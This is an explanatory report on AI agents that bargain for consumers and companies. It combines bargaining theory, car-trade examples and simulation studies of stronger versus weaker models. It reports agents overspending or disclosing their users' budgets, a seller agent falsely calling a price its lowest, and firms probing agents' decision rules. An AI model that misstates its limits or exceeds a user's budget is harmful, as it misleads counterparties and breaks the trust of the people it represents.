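# When a Consumer's AI Agent Bargains with a Company's AI Agent

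## Buyers, sellers and the agents that bargain for them

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for someone, choosing the steps as it goes. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write. People have begun to use agents to find goods, haggle over prices, cancel subscriptions and complain about bad service, and businesses increasingly respond with agents of their own. When both sides use agents, two programs settle terms between a consumer and a company, possibly without any human reading the conversation.

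A consumer agent is an AI system that searches, negotiates or buys for a private person. A corporate agent sells, negotiates or handles customers for a business. The person or company that an agent acts for is its principal. Economists have long used this term for people who hire human agents, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply it to both shoppers and businesses in *The Coasean Singularity?*.

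The car trade already has agents for both buyers and sellers. CarEdge, an American company, sells access to a consumer agent for $40 a month. According to Smith's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025), the customer names the exact vehicle, and the agent sets up its own email address and phone number and bargains with dealers under that alias. Chris Hudson, who manages a Subaru dealership in Salt Lake City, tried the agent on his own sales staff, who negotiated with it for four hours without realising that it was a machine. He then built a selling agent. According to CDG News' *First publicly known agent-to-agent car deal goes down in Salt Lake City* (2026), Hudson believes that he went on to make the first car sale between two agents, and he estimates that such sales make up about half a percent of the trade's volume. CarEdge's agent has been through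 more than 100,000 negotiations with human salespeople, so consumer agents that buy cars still usually bargain with people.

### One car and two limits

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $24,000 for a used car, and the dealer would accept as little as $20,000. Economists call these limits reservation prices. The $4,000 gap between them is the surplus, which the agreed price divides between buyer and dealer. At $23,000, the buyer pays $1,000 less than their limit and the dealer gets $3,000 more than its limit, so the buyer's share of the surplus is a quarter. In general, the buyer's share is the buyer's reservation price minus the agreed price, divided by the surplus.

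A party's reservation price depends heavily on its outside option, the best it can get if this negotiation fails. The buyer may stop at $24,000 because a lot across town has an equally good car at that price, and the dealer may stop at $20,000 because an auction would bring that much. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) set up the simulated grocery trades in *Used Car Salesbots?* this way, telling each agent in its instructions that it can always buy or sell on the open market at its own reservation price.

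A buyer's share of the surplus reflects how the bargaining went, given the limits, much more than whether the buyer was in a good position to begin with. If the lot across town cuts its price to $22,000, the buyer's reservation price also falls to $22,000. The surplus shrinks to $2,000, and an even split now means a price of $21,000 instead of $22,000. The buyer gets half the surplus in both cases but pays $1,000 less after the cut because the alternative is better.

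### How an agent negotiates

The buyer first tells the agent which car they want, how much they can spend and perhaps how soon they need it. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people cannot state all their preferences fully or consistently, and that the agent can misread the ones they do state. Either problem can leave the buyer with the wrong car, even if the agent bargains well. Shahidi and colleagues expect more trouble for home buyers than for home sellers, since sellers care mainly about price and speed while buyers may care about dozens of things. A car buyer presumably falls somewhere in between.

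The agent's developer turns the instructions into a prompt, the text that the model reads before the conversation starts. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over real products, including cars. The prompt for the buyer's agent listed the product's features, its retail price and the user's budget. The agent was to get the lowest possible price and reject anything over budget, and its guidelines on conduct included advice not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller's agent had a matching prompt that also included the wholesale cost, which the buyer's agent never saw.

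Each side in the used-car sale has a private figure of this kind, $24,000 for the buyer's agent and $20,000 for the dealer's, and either would benefit greatly from learning the other's. The prompt protects these numbers rather weakly. The budget is in the same text the model uses to write its messages, and the only safeguard is a line advising the model not to reveal it. Zhu and colleagues found that many buyer agents readily revealed the budget when the seller asked for it. The seller then made offers near that number, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyer's agent accepted. The strongest models tested did not overpay in this way, but the weaker ones did when their users had money to spare.

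The agents then take turns, each reading the other's last message and offer and writing a reply, usually with a new price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also have each agent write one to three sentences about its strategy, hidden from the other agent, so that readers can compare the plan with the messages. In one of their trials, the item was a loaf of bread. The buyer could pay up to $2.64, and the seller, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, could accept as little as $1.32. The seller's private plan was to open high and concede slowly, and it opened at $3.20. By the fourth round it was telling the buyer that it could not go below $2.30, though it could have gone almost a dollar lower. They closed at $2.30, which left the buyer with about a quarter of the surplus, similar to the buyer's share in the used-car sale at $23,000.

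The agents also need a rule for when a deal has been reached. In the bread trial, both agents named a price in each round, and once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, the sale went through at the midpoint. Zhu and colleagues let their agents talk freely and used a separate model to classify the buyer's replies as accept, reject or continue. Thirty rounds without a decision counted as a refusal. A commercial service could use either method, or it could ask the consumer to approve the offer, which is safer because a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases, and OpenAI's much stronger o3 did so in almost 3%. Newer models may well do better, but as long as the limit is only an instruction, keeping to it depends on the model.

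Payment can be subject to stricter checks than bargaining. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, a technical specification for purchases through agents, the buyer can either review and sign the final checkout or sign a set of limits in advance and let the agent complete a purchase within them. The merchant must verify the signed authorisation with deterministic code, not a language model, before completing the sale, and signed receipts give both sides evidence for any later dispute. If a buyer signs a limit at their reservation price of $24,000, this check protects them from paying $25,000, even if the dealer's agent persuades the buyer's agent to accept that price. But the check would allow either $20,100 or $23,900, so the division of the surplus still depends entirely on the bargaining.

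### Where the footing is unequal

A person who buys a car every few years bargains with a dealer who sells cars every day. Shahidi and colleagues think that agents could narrow this gap in experience, because an agent can draw on records of many transactions and, since it needs only computing power, can negotiate with many sellers at once. But the dealer can use an agent too, and the two sides may still be unequal in any of five ways.

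- The buyer's agent may run on a weaker model than the dealer's, which creates a capability gap, a difference in negotiating strength between the models on the two sides.
- The dealer may have more information, such as what it paid for the car, what repairs the car has had and what similar cars sold for last month.
- The buyer may have fewer alternatives, as when their old car has broken down and no other dealer within reach has anything suitable.
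- The dealer may restrict the buyer's access, by shutting outside agents out of its stock and prices or by serving them worse than it serves customers on its own website.
- The buyer's agent may have divided loyalty, because the company that supplies it also earns money from sellers.

Fixing one of these problems can cause another. Shoppers can bring their own agent, which is more likely to follow their wishes, but platforms may deny it access. Or they can use the selling platform's agent, which Shahidi and colleagues compare to rented shoes at a bowling alley. That agent works well on the platform and has full access to it, but may steer shoppers towards whatever suits the platform.

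### Three separate questions

Whether two agents made a deal, whether it was efficient, and who gained from it are separate questions, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

The deal rate is the easiest result to measure and the least informative, because a seller's agent that agrees to everything will have a high one. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 sold readily at thin margins and had the lowest total profit of any seller. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed so few sales that its total suffered.

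In economics, a bargain's efficiency is the share of the possible surplus that the two sides realise between them, however they divide it. Selling the used car at $20,500 is as efficient as selling it at $23,500, because either sale realises the full $4,000. If the agents fail to agree, the whole surplus is lost. Weeks of haggling before a deal would use up part of it, because the buyer pays for taxis and the car loses value on the lot in the meantime.

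*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. Nine models played firms in a supply chain and reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations. They captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before accounting for the cost of delay. But they took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay reduced the surplus by 21% to 34%, depending on how patient the parties were. These figures don't measure which side did better. On a separate measure of that, the company behind a model predicted the direction of the gains more reliably than the model's capability rank did. Because both sides were businesses, the percentages are a poor guide to what happens when a person negotiates with a dealer.

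A deal can be fully efficient and still leave one side worse off than no deal would have. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained some of their agents to maximise financial gain, and in one trial between two such agents, five kilograms of salt sold for $6.50. The seller would have accepted $4.52, so it gained $1.98. The buyer could have bought the same salt on the open market for $6.17, so it lost 33 cents. Their combined gain was $1.65, the entire surplus available, so the deal would get a perfect efficiency score.

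Who gained is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires knowing both sides' reservation prices. In a simulation, the experimenters set them. In an actual sale, the dealer has good reason to hide its own, and the buyer sees only a discount. Smith reports an example from CarEdge in which its agent brought a Toyota RAV4 down from a first quote of $37,356 to $35,600, a saving of $1,756. If the buyer would have paid at most the first quote and the dealer would have gone no lower than $35,000, the buyer obtained about three quarters of the surplus. If the dealer's minimum was instead $32,000, the buyer obtained about a third. The discount is the same in both cases, and it also depends on the opening quote, which the dealer chooses.

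A buyer's satisfaction does not show that their agent got them a good deal. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, LaMontagne imagines a person who is pleased with the price of the car insurance their agent bought, but cannot tell whether a better offer existed or whether the agent had a reason to favour sponsored products. Similarly, in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which involved real goods, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse deals and did not notice.

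The evidence comes from bargaining theory, simulated negotiations, trades of real goods, tests of manipulation, businesses' terms and practices, how companies fund consumer agents, audit methods, and contract and consumer law.

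## What bargaining theory predicts about an unequal match

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, gives the price two parties should agree on, given their limits, their alternatives and what they lose by waiting. The used-car sale is simple enough to analyze with the standard models, and the results show which of the buyer's disadvantages should affect the price and by how much.

### Equal skill, unequal patience

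In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should each expect to gain from a deal if they know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. He set out conditions for a reasonable answer. The parties should not settle for a deal if another would leave both better off. If they would choose a particular deal, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. And if their positions mirror each other, they should gain equally, a condition that Nash said expresses equal bargaining skill. He proved that only the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains meets these conditions, where each party's gain is measured from what it would have without a deal.

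At a price of p dollars, the car buyer gains 24,000 − p and the dealer gains p − 20,000. Nash's solution is the price that maximizes the product of these gains. That price is $22,000, an even split, where the product is 2,000 × 2,000, or 4 million. At $23,000, the product is 1,000 × 3,000, or 3 million. A worse haggler would presumably get less than half, but Nash assumed that both sides bargain equally well. Economists sometimes allow for unequal skill by raising the two gains to different powers before multiplying them. With powers of 0.3 for the buyer and 0.7 for the dealer, the buyer gets 30% of the surplus. This describes an unequal result without explaining it, because the theory doesn't include a way to determine the powers for particular bargainers.

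In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein published a model of the haggling itself. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys it and its variants. In Rubinstein's model, the buyer proposes a price, the dealer accepts or makes a counter-offer, and they take turns with no fixed end. Each round of delay makes a deal worth less. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.98 values a gain in the next round at 98% of the same gain now.

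Whoever proposes has to offer the other side as much as it could get by refusing and proposing next. Let b be the buyer's discount factor and s the dealer's. Let x be the share of the surplus that the buyer keeps when proposing, and y the share that the dealer keeps when proposing. Then 1 − x = s × y and 1 − y = b × x. Solving for x gives the buyer's share when the buyer goes first:

x = (1 − s) / (1 − b × s)

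If both factors are 0.98, the buyer gets 50.5% of the surplus, about $2,020, and pays $21,980. The $20 above an even split comes from going first. If the buyer's old car has broken down and their factor drops to 0.90, their share falls to 17%, about $678, and the price rises to $23,322. In the model, the two sides agree in the first round in both cases, so the impatient buyer pays more even though there is no delay.

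Faster agents don't remove this handicap. If 0.90 and 0.98 are the discount factors for a whole day and the agents exchange offers every second, going first no longer matters, but the buyer's share still depends on how the two rates of impatience compare, and it comes to about $644. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be patient hagglers and note that an agent can start early, for instance by negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. Starting early does make the buyer more patient in the sense that matters here, but having a tireless agent helps less if the buyer is paying for taxis during the negotiation.

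Rubinstein also considered bargainers who pay a fixed cost per round, which resembles a fee for computing power. If each round costs the buyer 20 cents and the dealer 10 cents, a buyer who goes first gets 10 cents of the $4,000. If the costs are swapped, the buyer gets all of it. Real agents are unlikely to behave like this, but the example shows that a small detail of the set-up can greatly change the outcome.

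### A rival dealer

Suppose the car is worth $24,000 to the buyer whatever anyone else charges, and a second dealer offers an equally good car at a fixed $23,000. Buying there would give the buyer a gain of $1,000. If Nash's solution counts only the buyer's gain beyond that $1,000, the price falls to $21,500. This is the same as lowering the buyer's reservation price to $23,000 and splitting what remains.

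In Rubinstein's model, however, a buyer who can get $2,020 by staying has no reason to leave for $1,000, so the first dealer can ignore the threat and the price stays at $21,980. Under what economists call the outside-option principle, an alternative changes the deal only if it is better than what the party would get by continuing to bargain, in which case the other side has to roughly match it. The table gives the price in each case when the buyer goes first and the dealer's discount factor is 0.98.

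| Rival's price | Buyer's discount factor | Nash's solution | Alternating offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.98 | $22,000 | $21,980 |
| No rival | 0.90 | $22,000 | $23,322 |
| $23,000 | 0.98 | $21,500 | $21,980 |
| $23,000 | 0.90 | $21,500 | $22,940 |
| $21,000 | 0.98 | $20,500 | $20,980 |

In the alternating-offers model, having a rival seller at $23,000 saves the patient buyer nothing and the impatient buyer $382. So a platform that keeps consumer agents from seeing other sellers' prices would most hurt the buyers who bargain worst.

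The two methods differ because they assume different reasons for settling. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares bargainers who dislike delay with bargainers who fear that the talks will break down. If a dropped connection or another customer could end the talks and send the buyer to the rival, then the rival's price is the right starting point for Nash's solution, and $21,500 is the better prediction. If the parties settle only to avoid delay, the buyer never goes to the rival, and $21,980 is the better prediction. An unreliable connection could therefore lower the price by $480, even though nobody intended it as a bargaining rule.

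Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested the principle on people, and it predicted their deals well. But the principle depends on who can walk away and when. In a bazaar, only the person who has just heard an offer can leave. In what economists call a high-tech market, the person who made the offer can also leave as soon as the other refuses, so any offer can be an ultimatum. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, explains that first proposers should have much more power in a high-tech market, and his experiment with people broadly supported this. A dealer's system that closes the session when a consumer agent rejects a price is a high-tech market in this sense.

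The predictions also become vaguer if the rival bargains too. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can turn to either of two buyers, which is the car sale in reverse. If the parties are patient and their behaviour can depend on earlier failed talks, the one with two possible partners may get anything from half of the larger surplus to all of it. The car buyer could therefore pay anything from $22,000 down to $20,000. Abreu and Manea need extra conditions to predict a single price, including that a failed negotiation with a partner must not greatly raise the chance of trading with that partner later.

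### What secrecy costs

All of these models assume that the buyer and the dealer know each other's limits, but in the actual sale each knows only its own. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that in this situation no bargaining procedure can produce a sale every time the buyer values the car more than the dealer does, unless an outsider puts in money or someone takes part expecting to lose. The theorem assumes that the two limits are independent, that their ranges overlap, and that each side knows only the range of the other's limit and how likely each value in it is. Buyers gain by bidding below their limit and sellers by asking above theirs, so some worthwhile sales don't happen. Cleverer agents cannot solve this by inventing better rules, because the theorem covers all possible rules.

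Suppose each side thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $18,000 to $26,000. Each names one price, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, the car sells at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a buyer with a limit of $24,000 bids about $22,667, a dealer with a limit of $20,000 asks about $21,333, and the price is $22,000. A buyer with a limit of $21,500 bids only $21,000, which is below that dealer's ask, so there is no sale, although a price of $20,750 would have left both better off. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure yields larger gains on average in this example, even though a sale happens only if the buyer's limit is at least $2,000 above the dealer's. About 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains, so the total gain falls by only about 16%.

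A profit-seeking broker makes matters worse. If the two sides can trade only through the broker, its most profitable rule is to arrange a sale only if the buyer's limit exceeds the dealer's by at least $4,000. In our used-car example the gap is exactly $4,000, so the broker pays the dealer $20,000, charges the buyer $24,000 and keeps the whole surplus. A platform that supplied both agents and controlled the only channel between them might be able to do something similar.

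Other work limits the theorem's reach. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that private information need not destroy more than half of the possible gains if the typical buyer values the good more than the typical seller does. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) found that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible if a person's valuation of a good can depend on how much money they have. More important for shoppers, the loss from private information shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Another version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* credits this result to many economists.

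Both sides lose some sales when they keep their limits secret, but a buyer can do much worse if only the buyer's limit is revealed. A dealer who knew that limit and could make one final offer would ask for just under $24,000, leaving the buyer with almost no gain. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, some buyer agents exposed their users to this risk by revealing their budgets. However, models do not always use information well, and in some simulations the better-informed one has done worse.

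### Tied hands and long memories

A buyer can sometimes gain by giving an agent less freedom. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling looks back on the idea behind his 1956 essay on bargaining, that a party can force an opponent to concede by limiting its own options. For example, the buyer could send an agent with no authority to pay more than $21,000 and then be unreachable. If the dealer believes this, it can either sell at $21,000 and gain $1,000 or lose the sale. Selling is better for the dealer, so the buyer gains $3,000.

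The signed spending limits in AP2's specification might strengthen a buyer's bargaining position, because they would let the buyer prove that the agent cannot pay more. But if the dealer could read a limit of $24,000, it would weaken that position by revealing how much the agent can spend. The dealer also has little reason to take a limit seriously if the buyer can sign a new one within a minute.

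The dealer can also restrict its agent, say by refusing it authority to sell below $23,000 and leaving customers no manager to call. If both sides do this, they lose a sale that would have made them $4,000 better off in total. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models bargaining as a contest of this kind, in which a bargainer's power to commit comes from what it would lose by backing down. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues doubt that bargainers can often commit at all, since the other side can dismiss an ultimatum that the bargainer making it would regret carrying out.

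Businesses may find it easier to commit than their customers. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter (1974) compares people who go to court once ("one-shotters") with repeat players such as insurance companies. A repeat player has a reputation to protect, which makes its refusals more believable. It also writes the standard contract, has specialists available and can lobby to change the rules. With many similar cases, it can take risks that pay off on average, while an injured claimant with one large claim has to play safe. The only advantage Galanter gives one-shotters is that they can fight as hard as they like without fearing reprisals in later cases.

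Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, distinguishes two arguments in Galanter's article, one about resources and one about repetition. AI agents could separate these two advantages in practice. A first-time car buyer might use a model as strong as the dealer's but still lack the dealer's experience from repeated sales.

A firm gains more from repeated negotiation when it keeps meeting the same model. Suppose a chain of dealers negotiates with one popular consumer agent thousands of times a year. The chain picks out buyers who seem to have limits near $24,000 and tries three final prices on them at random. In this invented example, the agent accepts $22,000 in 95% of cases, $23,000 in 90% and $23,800 in 60%. If the chain's minimum is $20,000, those prices earn it an average of $1,900, $2,700 and $2,280 per negotiation above that minimum. A hundred trials of each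 price would be plenty to show that $23,000 is the most profitable, and the chain could then hold out for it against every similar buyer with that agent. Human buyers differ more in how they concede, so haggling with one reveals less about the next. The chain needs good records to do this, but not a stronger model. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to have growing reasons to exploit agents' decision rules, and liken this to the tricks that websites use to climb search rankings.

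A company that supplies agents to many buyers, such as CarEdge, is a repeat player too, and it may see all of their negotiations, while each buyer sees only one. It could study how dealers concede, make its own agent less predictable, or let dealers know that the agent always walks away above a certain price. A single buyer could hardly build a reputation for walking away. But keeping that reputation might mean that this week's customer goes without a car so that next month's customers pay less. Galanter's repeat players give up gains in one case for the sake of later ones, and a consumer may not want to be the customer who loses out. These advantages also depend on the supplier being on the buyer's side, which is less certain if sellers pay it.

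### Whether cheap agents help the weaker side

Shahidi and colleagues make the hopeful case that agents could make search and haggling nearly effortless, so a buyer could collect quotes from every dealer within reach. They think shoppers would gain most where firms now profit from customers' mistakes, as when people choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones. For the car buyer, easier search means more dealers competing, and enough competition would push the price towards the lowest the dealers would accept, even if the buyer's agent haggled badly.

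They also caution that the internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, although many economists expected it to. Firms may respond to capable agents by making their prices harder to compare. If agents reveal what their users want, sellers can tailor products to those users but also charge them more.

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) worry about who has an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. Agents may compete directly, so a weak one can lead to a worse deal. Companies could run more agents on better models, and use them to spread the false scarcity and hidden information common in online shops. People with few other resources would depend most on their agents and suffer most when the agents failed. But Sharp and colleagues do not think inequality has to grow. As models become cheaper to run, a basic agent may become good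 enough for most purposes, and widely available consumer agents could compare prices and flag deceptive ones. Each paper has an author at a company with an interest in the subject: Fradkin at Amazon and Gabriel at Google DeepMind.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for inequality between agents: a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials would do little for a car buyer, since a dealer has no reason to use a weaker agent. The paper also predicts that agents will weaken online platforms' hold over their users, and it leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing kinds.

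The outcome depends heavily on whether the consumer can go elsewhere. The hopeful case is strong for a common model of car, with many dealers and open listings, but much weaker for refunds and cancellations. A customer who wants their money back from an airline cannot take the claim to a different airline, so free search doesn't help them, and the result depends on patience, commitment and skill. The outcome also depends on how far extra capability keeps improving an agent's bargaining. If the benefit levels off early, a cheap agent will soon do about as well as an expensive one; otherwise, the side with more money keeps its advantage.

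Nash's and Rubinstein's models cannot settle that last question because they leave out skill. According to Binmore and colleagues' survey, economists before Nash tended to attribute the division of a surplus to "bargaining ability", a vague notion that his rational bargainers made unnecessary. Language models make it relevant again. A rational buyer would ignore a seller's unsupported claim that it could go no lower, but the loaf in the bread trial sold at exactly the price the seller had falsely called its lowest. The theory also doesn't supply a discount factor for a model whose prompt mentions that the user needs a car by Friday. The model might treat this as a reason to concede, ignore it, or tell the dealer. Researchers can use $21,980 and $23,322 as benchmarks, but they have to run negotiations to find out how close a given model comes to them, or whether a stronger one would take more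 from the buyer.

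## Simulations that pit stronger models against weaker ones

Simulations can measure the bargaining skill that the theory leaves out. Researchers fix both sides' limits, let two agents haggle, and then replay the negotiation with a different model on one side. If the price moves consistently over many replays, the new model is probably the reason.

### Nine models and five budgets

Zhu and colleagues ran simulations that resemble ordinary shopping. The newest version of their paper, from September 2025, describes 100 real products across electronic devices, motor vehicles and real estate. They drew 50 at random and had nine models negotiate over each. Five of the models came from OpenAI (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5), two from DeepSeek (V3 and R1) and two from Alibaba (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B). Every model played both buyer and seller against all nine, including itself,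 which makes 81 pairings.

The buyer's budget was set at one of five levels. For a Toyota Camry with a list price of $26,995 and a wholesale cost of $21,596, for example, the levels were 120% of the list price ($32,394), the list price, the midpoint between list price and cost ($24,296), the cost, and 80% of the cost ($17,277). At the lowest level, no price suits both sides, so the right outcome is no sale. Each pairing negotiated once per product and budget, for a total of 20,250 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each.

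The main measure is the price-reduction rate, which is the list price minus the final price, divided by the list price. A Camry that sells for $25,346 has a rate of 6.1%. Like CarEdge's discounts, this rate does not measure the buyer's share of the surplus. If a buyer's budget is the most they would pay, the same price gives a buyer with a $26,995 budget about 31% of the surplus and a buyer with a $32,394 budget about 65%.

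By this measure o3 was the strongest negotiator in both roles, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came next, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest. But o3 closed fewer sales than average at every budget level. GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit as a seller, 13.3 times GPT-3.5's, while DeepSeek-R1 made 12 times GPT-3.5's. Models with better scores on general tests tended to bargain better (the correlation with MMLU, a broad exam for language models, was 0.93), though a handful of models is weak evidence for a general rule. In a separate test of six sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger versions got better prices as buyers and as sellers.

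The seller's model affected the discount far more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the gap between the best and worst sellers was 14.9 points. On the Camry, those gaps are worth about $700 and $4,000. This is plausibly because haggling starts from the list price and only the seller can lower it, so a firm seller can refuse whatever discount the buyer asks for. If this holds in real shops, the price depends mostly on the firm's choice of model, which the shopper cannot influence.

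### What the weaker side lost

To measure the financial effect of the gap, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared it with three weak ones. They used 39 deals that all seven pairings had completed. The changes in the last column are calculated from the average payments.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Average payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
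| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $1,423,090 | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $1,452,699 | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | $1,454,633 | +2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $1,438,834 | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $1,221,980 | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | $1,314,796 | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | $1,325,570 | −6.9% |

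A buyer with a weak agent paid about 1% to 2% more, and a seller with a weak agent took in about 7% to 14% less. These percentages are a poor guide to everyday purchases because the average payment was $1.4 million, which means that houses dominate the results. The 39 deals add up to about $55 million, so paying double for a $1,000 phone would raise that total by less than 0.002%.

The average discounts, which seem to count each product equally, show a bigger effect on buyers. GPT-3.5 got less than half the discount DeepSeek-R1 got from the same seller. On the Camry, that would mean $807 off the price instead of $1,649.

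The sellers' losses are also larger than they look. Zhu and colleagues write that weak sellers "earn" up to 14% less, but that figure is the drop in the price the buyer paid, without subtracting the seller's costs. At the average discounts in the table, a dealer whose agent runs on GPT-3.5 would sell the Camry for about $22,311 instead of $25,346. Its profit would fall 81%, from $3,750 to $715.

That calculation relies on wholesale costs that Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate from each product's list price and features. Its figure for the Camry is exactly 80% of the list price, which looks like a rule of thumb. Three of the five budgets also depend on these estimates. The discounts don't, so they are the more reliable result.

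The table also omits any sale that a weak agent lost, because a case entered the comparison only if all seven pairings reached agreement. Zhu and colleagues deliberately did little to tune their prompts. A company that sells cars every day would tune its agent, and a shopper probably wouldn't, so the real gap between them could be larger than the simulated one. On the other hand, the simulated shopper had no second dealer to turn to, which could have widened the simulated gap.

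### Four ways to fail the user

Some buyers' agents failed in ways that had little to do with the other side's skill. Zhu and colleagues counted four kinds of these failures.

Buyers' agents sometimes paid more than the user's budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so most often, in nearly 12% of negotiations, and GPT-4o-mini least often, in 0.36%. The rate was 2.18% for GPT-4.1 and 6.25% for GPT-3.5. Every breach occurred with one of the three budgets set below the list price, where the rate was about 4.6% for o3 and 19.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone with a list price of about $1,000, although the user wanted to spend $500. Sellers' agents also sometimes sold below cost, in 0.31% of negotiations for o4-mini and 7.91% for Qwen2.5-7B.

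Some of the lower rates may partly reflect measurement error. GPT-4o judged the replies and recorded the prices, so a message it misread could look like a budget violation.

Some buyers' agents **paid more than the list price**, mostly when they had the largest budget. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models did this to some degree, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not. It often happened after the agent had revealed the budget.

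The prompt excerpt in Zhu and colleagues' main text includes advice to keep the budget private, but the full prompt in their appendix only forbids revealing "internal thoughts or strategy". If the models ran on the appendix version, some may have revealed the budget because they weren't told to keep it secret. That would be easier to fix than models ignoring the instruction, though shoppers may not think to add the warning when they give an agent their budget.

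In a **deadlock**, the agents used all 30 rounds without a deal or a refusal. This was most common among weak buyer agents with small budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum. Deadlocks waste computing power and time.

Agents with larger budgets bargained less. Average discounts varied by almost nine percentage points across budget levels. When the budget was at or above the list price, agents tended to accept the first price within it.

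Part of that difference is arithmetic, since a buyer with $21,596 needs at least a 20% discount to afford the Camry. Some of it could also be sensible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, a buyer who values the car more should bid more, because that buyer loses more if the sale falls through. But a budget is often just the money available. Someone with $32,394 in the bank has no reason to value a Camry at that amount when the list price is $26,995. A user who enters a bank balance as the budget may therefore get a less persistent agent.

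### Fifteen thousand trades with known limits

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) measured the surplus directly. They gave each agent a randomly drawn private reservation price for goods from Craigslist and Amazon. Five models, again playing both roles and also facing themselves, negotiated over the same 600 items, for 15,000 negotiations in total. A deal could benefit both sides on 400 of the items but not on the other 200.

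Their agents made binding offers through a separate command, so nobody had to guess whether a sentence was an offer. The seller posted a price first, and the two sides had ten rounds to bargain. Both prompts included negotiating advice and a step-by-step check of each deal against the limit.

The table gives each model's average share of the surplus in deals that closed within both limits, and then its share when failed negotiations count as zero.

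| Model | Buyer, closed deals | Seller, closed deals | Buyer, all | Seller, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

If these results held for the used car with its $4,000 surplus, a buyer using Gemini 2.5 Flash against a dealer using o3 would get 11.6% of the surplus and pay $23,536. A buyer using o3 against the same dealer would get 32.3% and pay $22,708, which is $828 less. Sellers did better than buyers in nearly every pairing, probably because they named the first price. But when DeepSeek-V3 bargained against itself, the split was nearly even, so going first does not guarantee a large advantage.

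The buyer's model mattered more here than in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Average shares differed by 23 percentage points between the best and worst buyers and by 27 between the best and worst sellers. The imbalance between the roles was much greater in the earlier study, perhaps partly because its fixed opponent, GPT-3.5, was poor in both.

o3 seems to have succeeded as a seller mostly by starting high and then conceding quickly enough to close 95.6% of its possible sales. It opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. This should work better for second-hand goods of uncertain value than for goods with a well-known price, since a dealer could hardly ask $60,000 for a car it would sell for $20,000. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and gave up soonest, and it had both the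 smallest share and the fewest deals. Its share rose from 17% on cheap goods to 30% on the most expensive.

A strong buyer could also push a weak seller into a loss. When no price suited both sides, sellers facing o3 still sold below their own limits 5% of the time. The rate was 11.5% for GPT-4.1, 9.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and zero when o3 faced itself. Buyers broke their own limits in at most 0.4% of these trades, whichever model was buying, and o3 did so in 0.1%. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, o3 had gone over budget in almost 3% of negotiations. The formal offers and the compulsory check are the most likely reasons for the improvement, and the company that supplies a consumer agent could add both.

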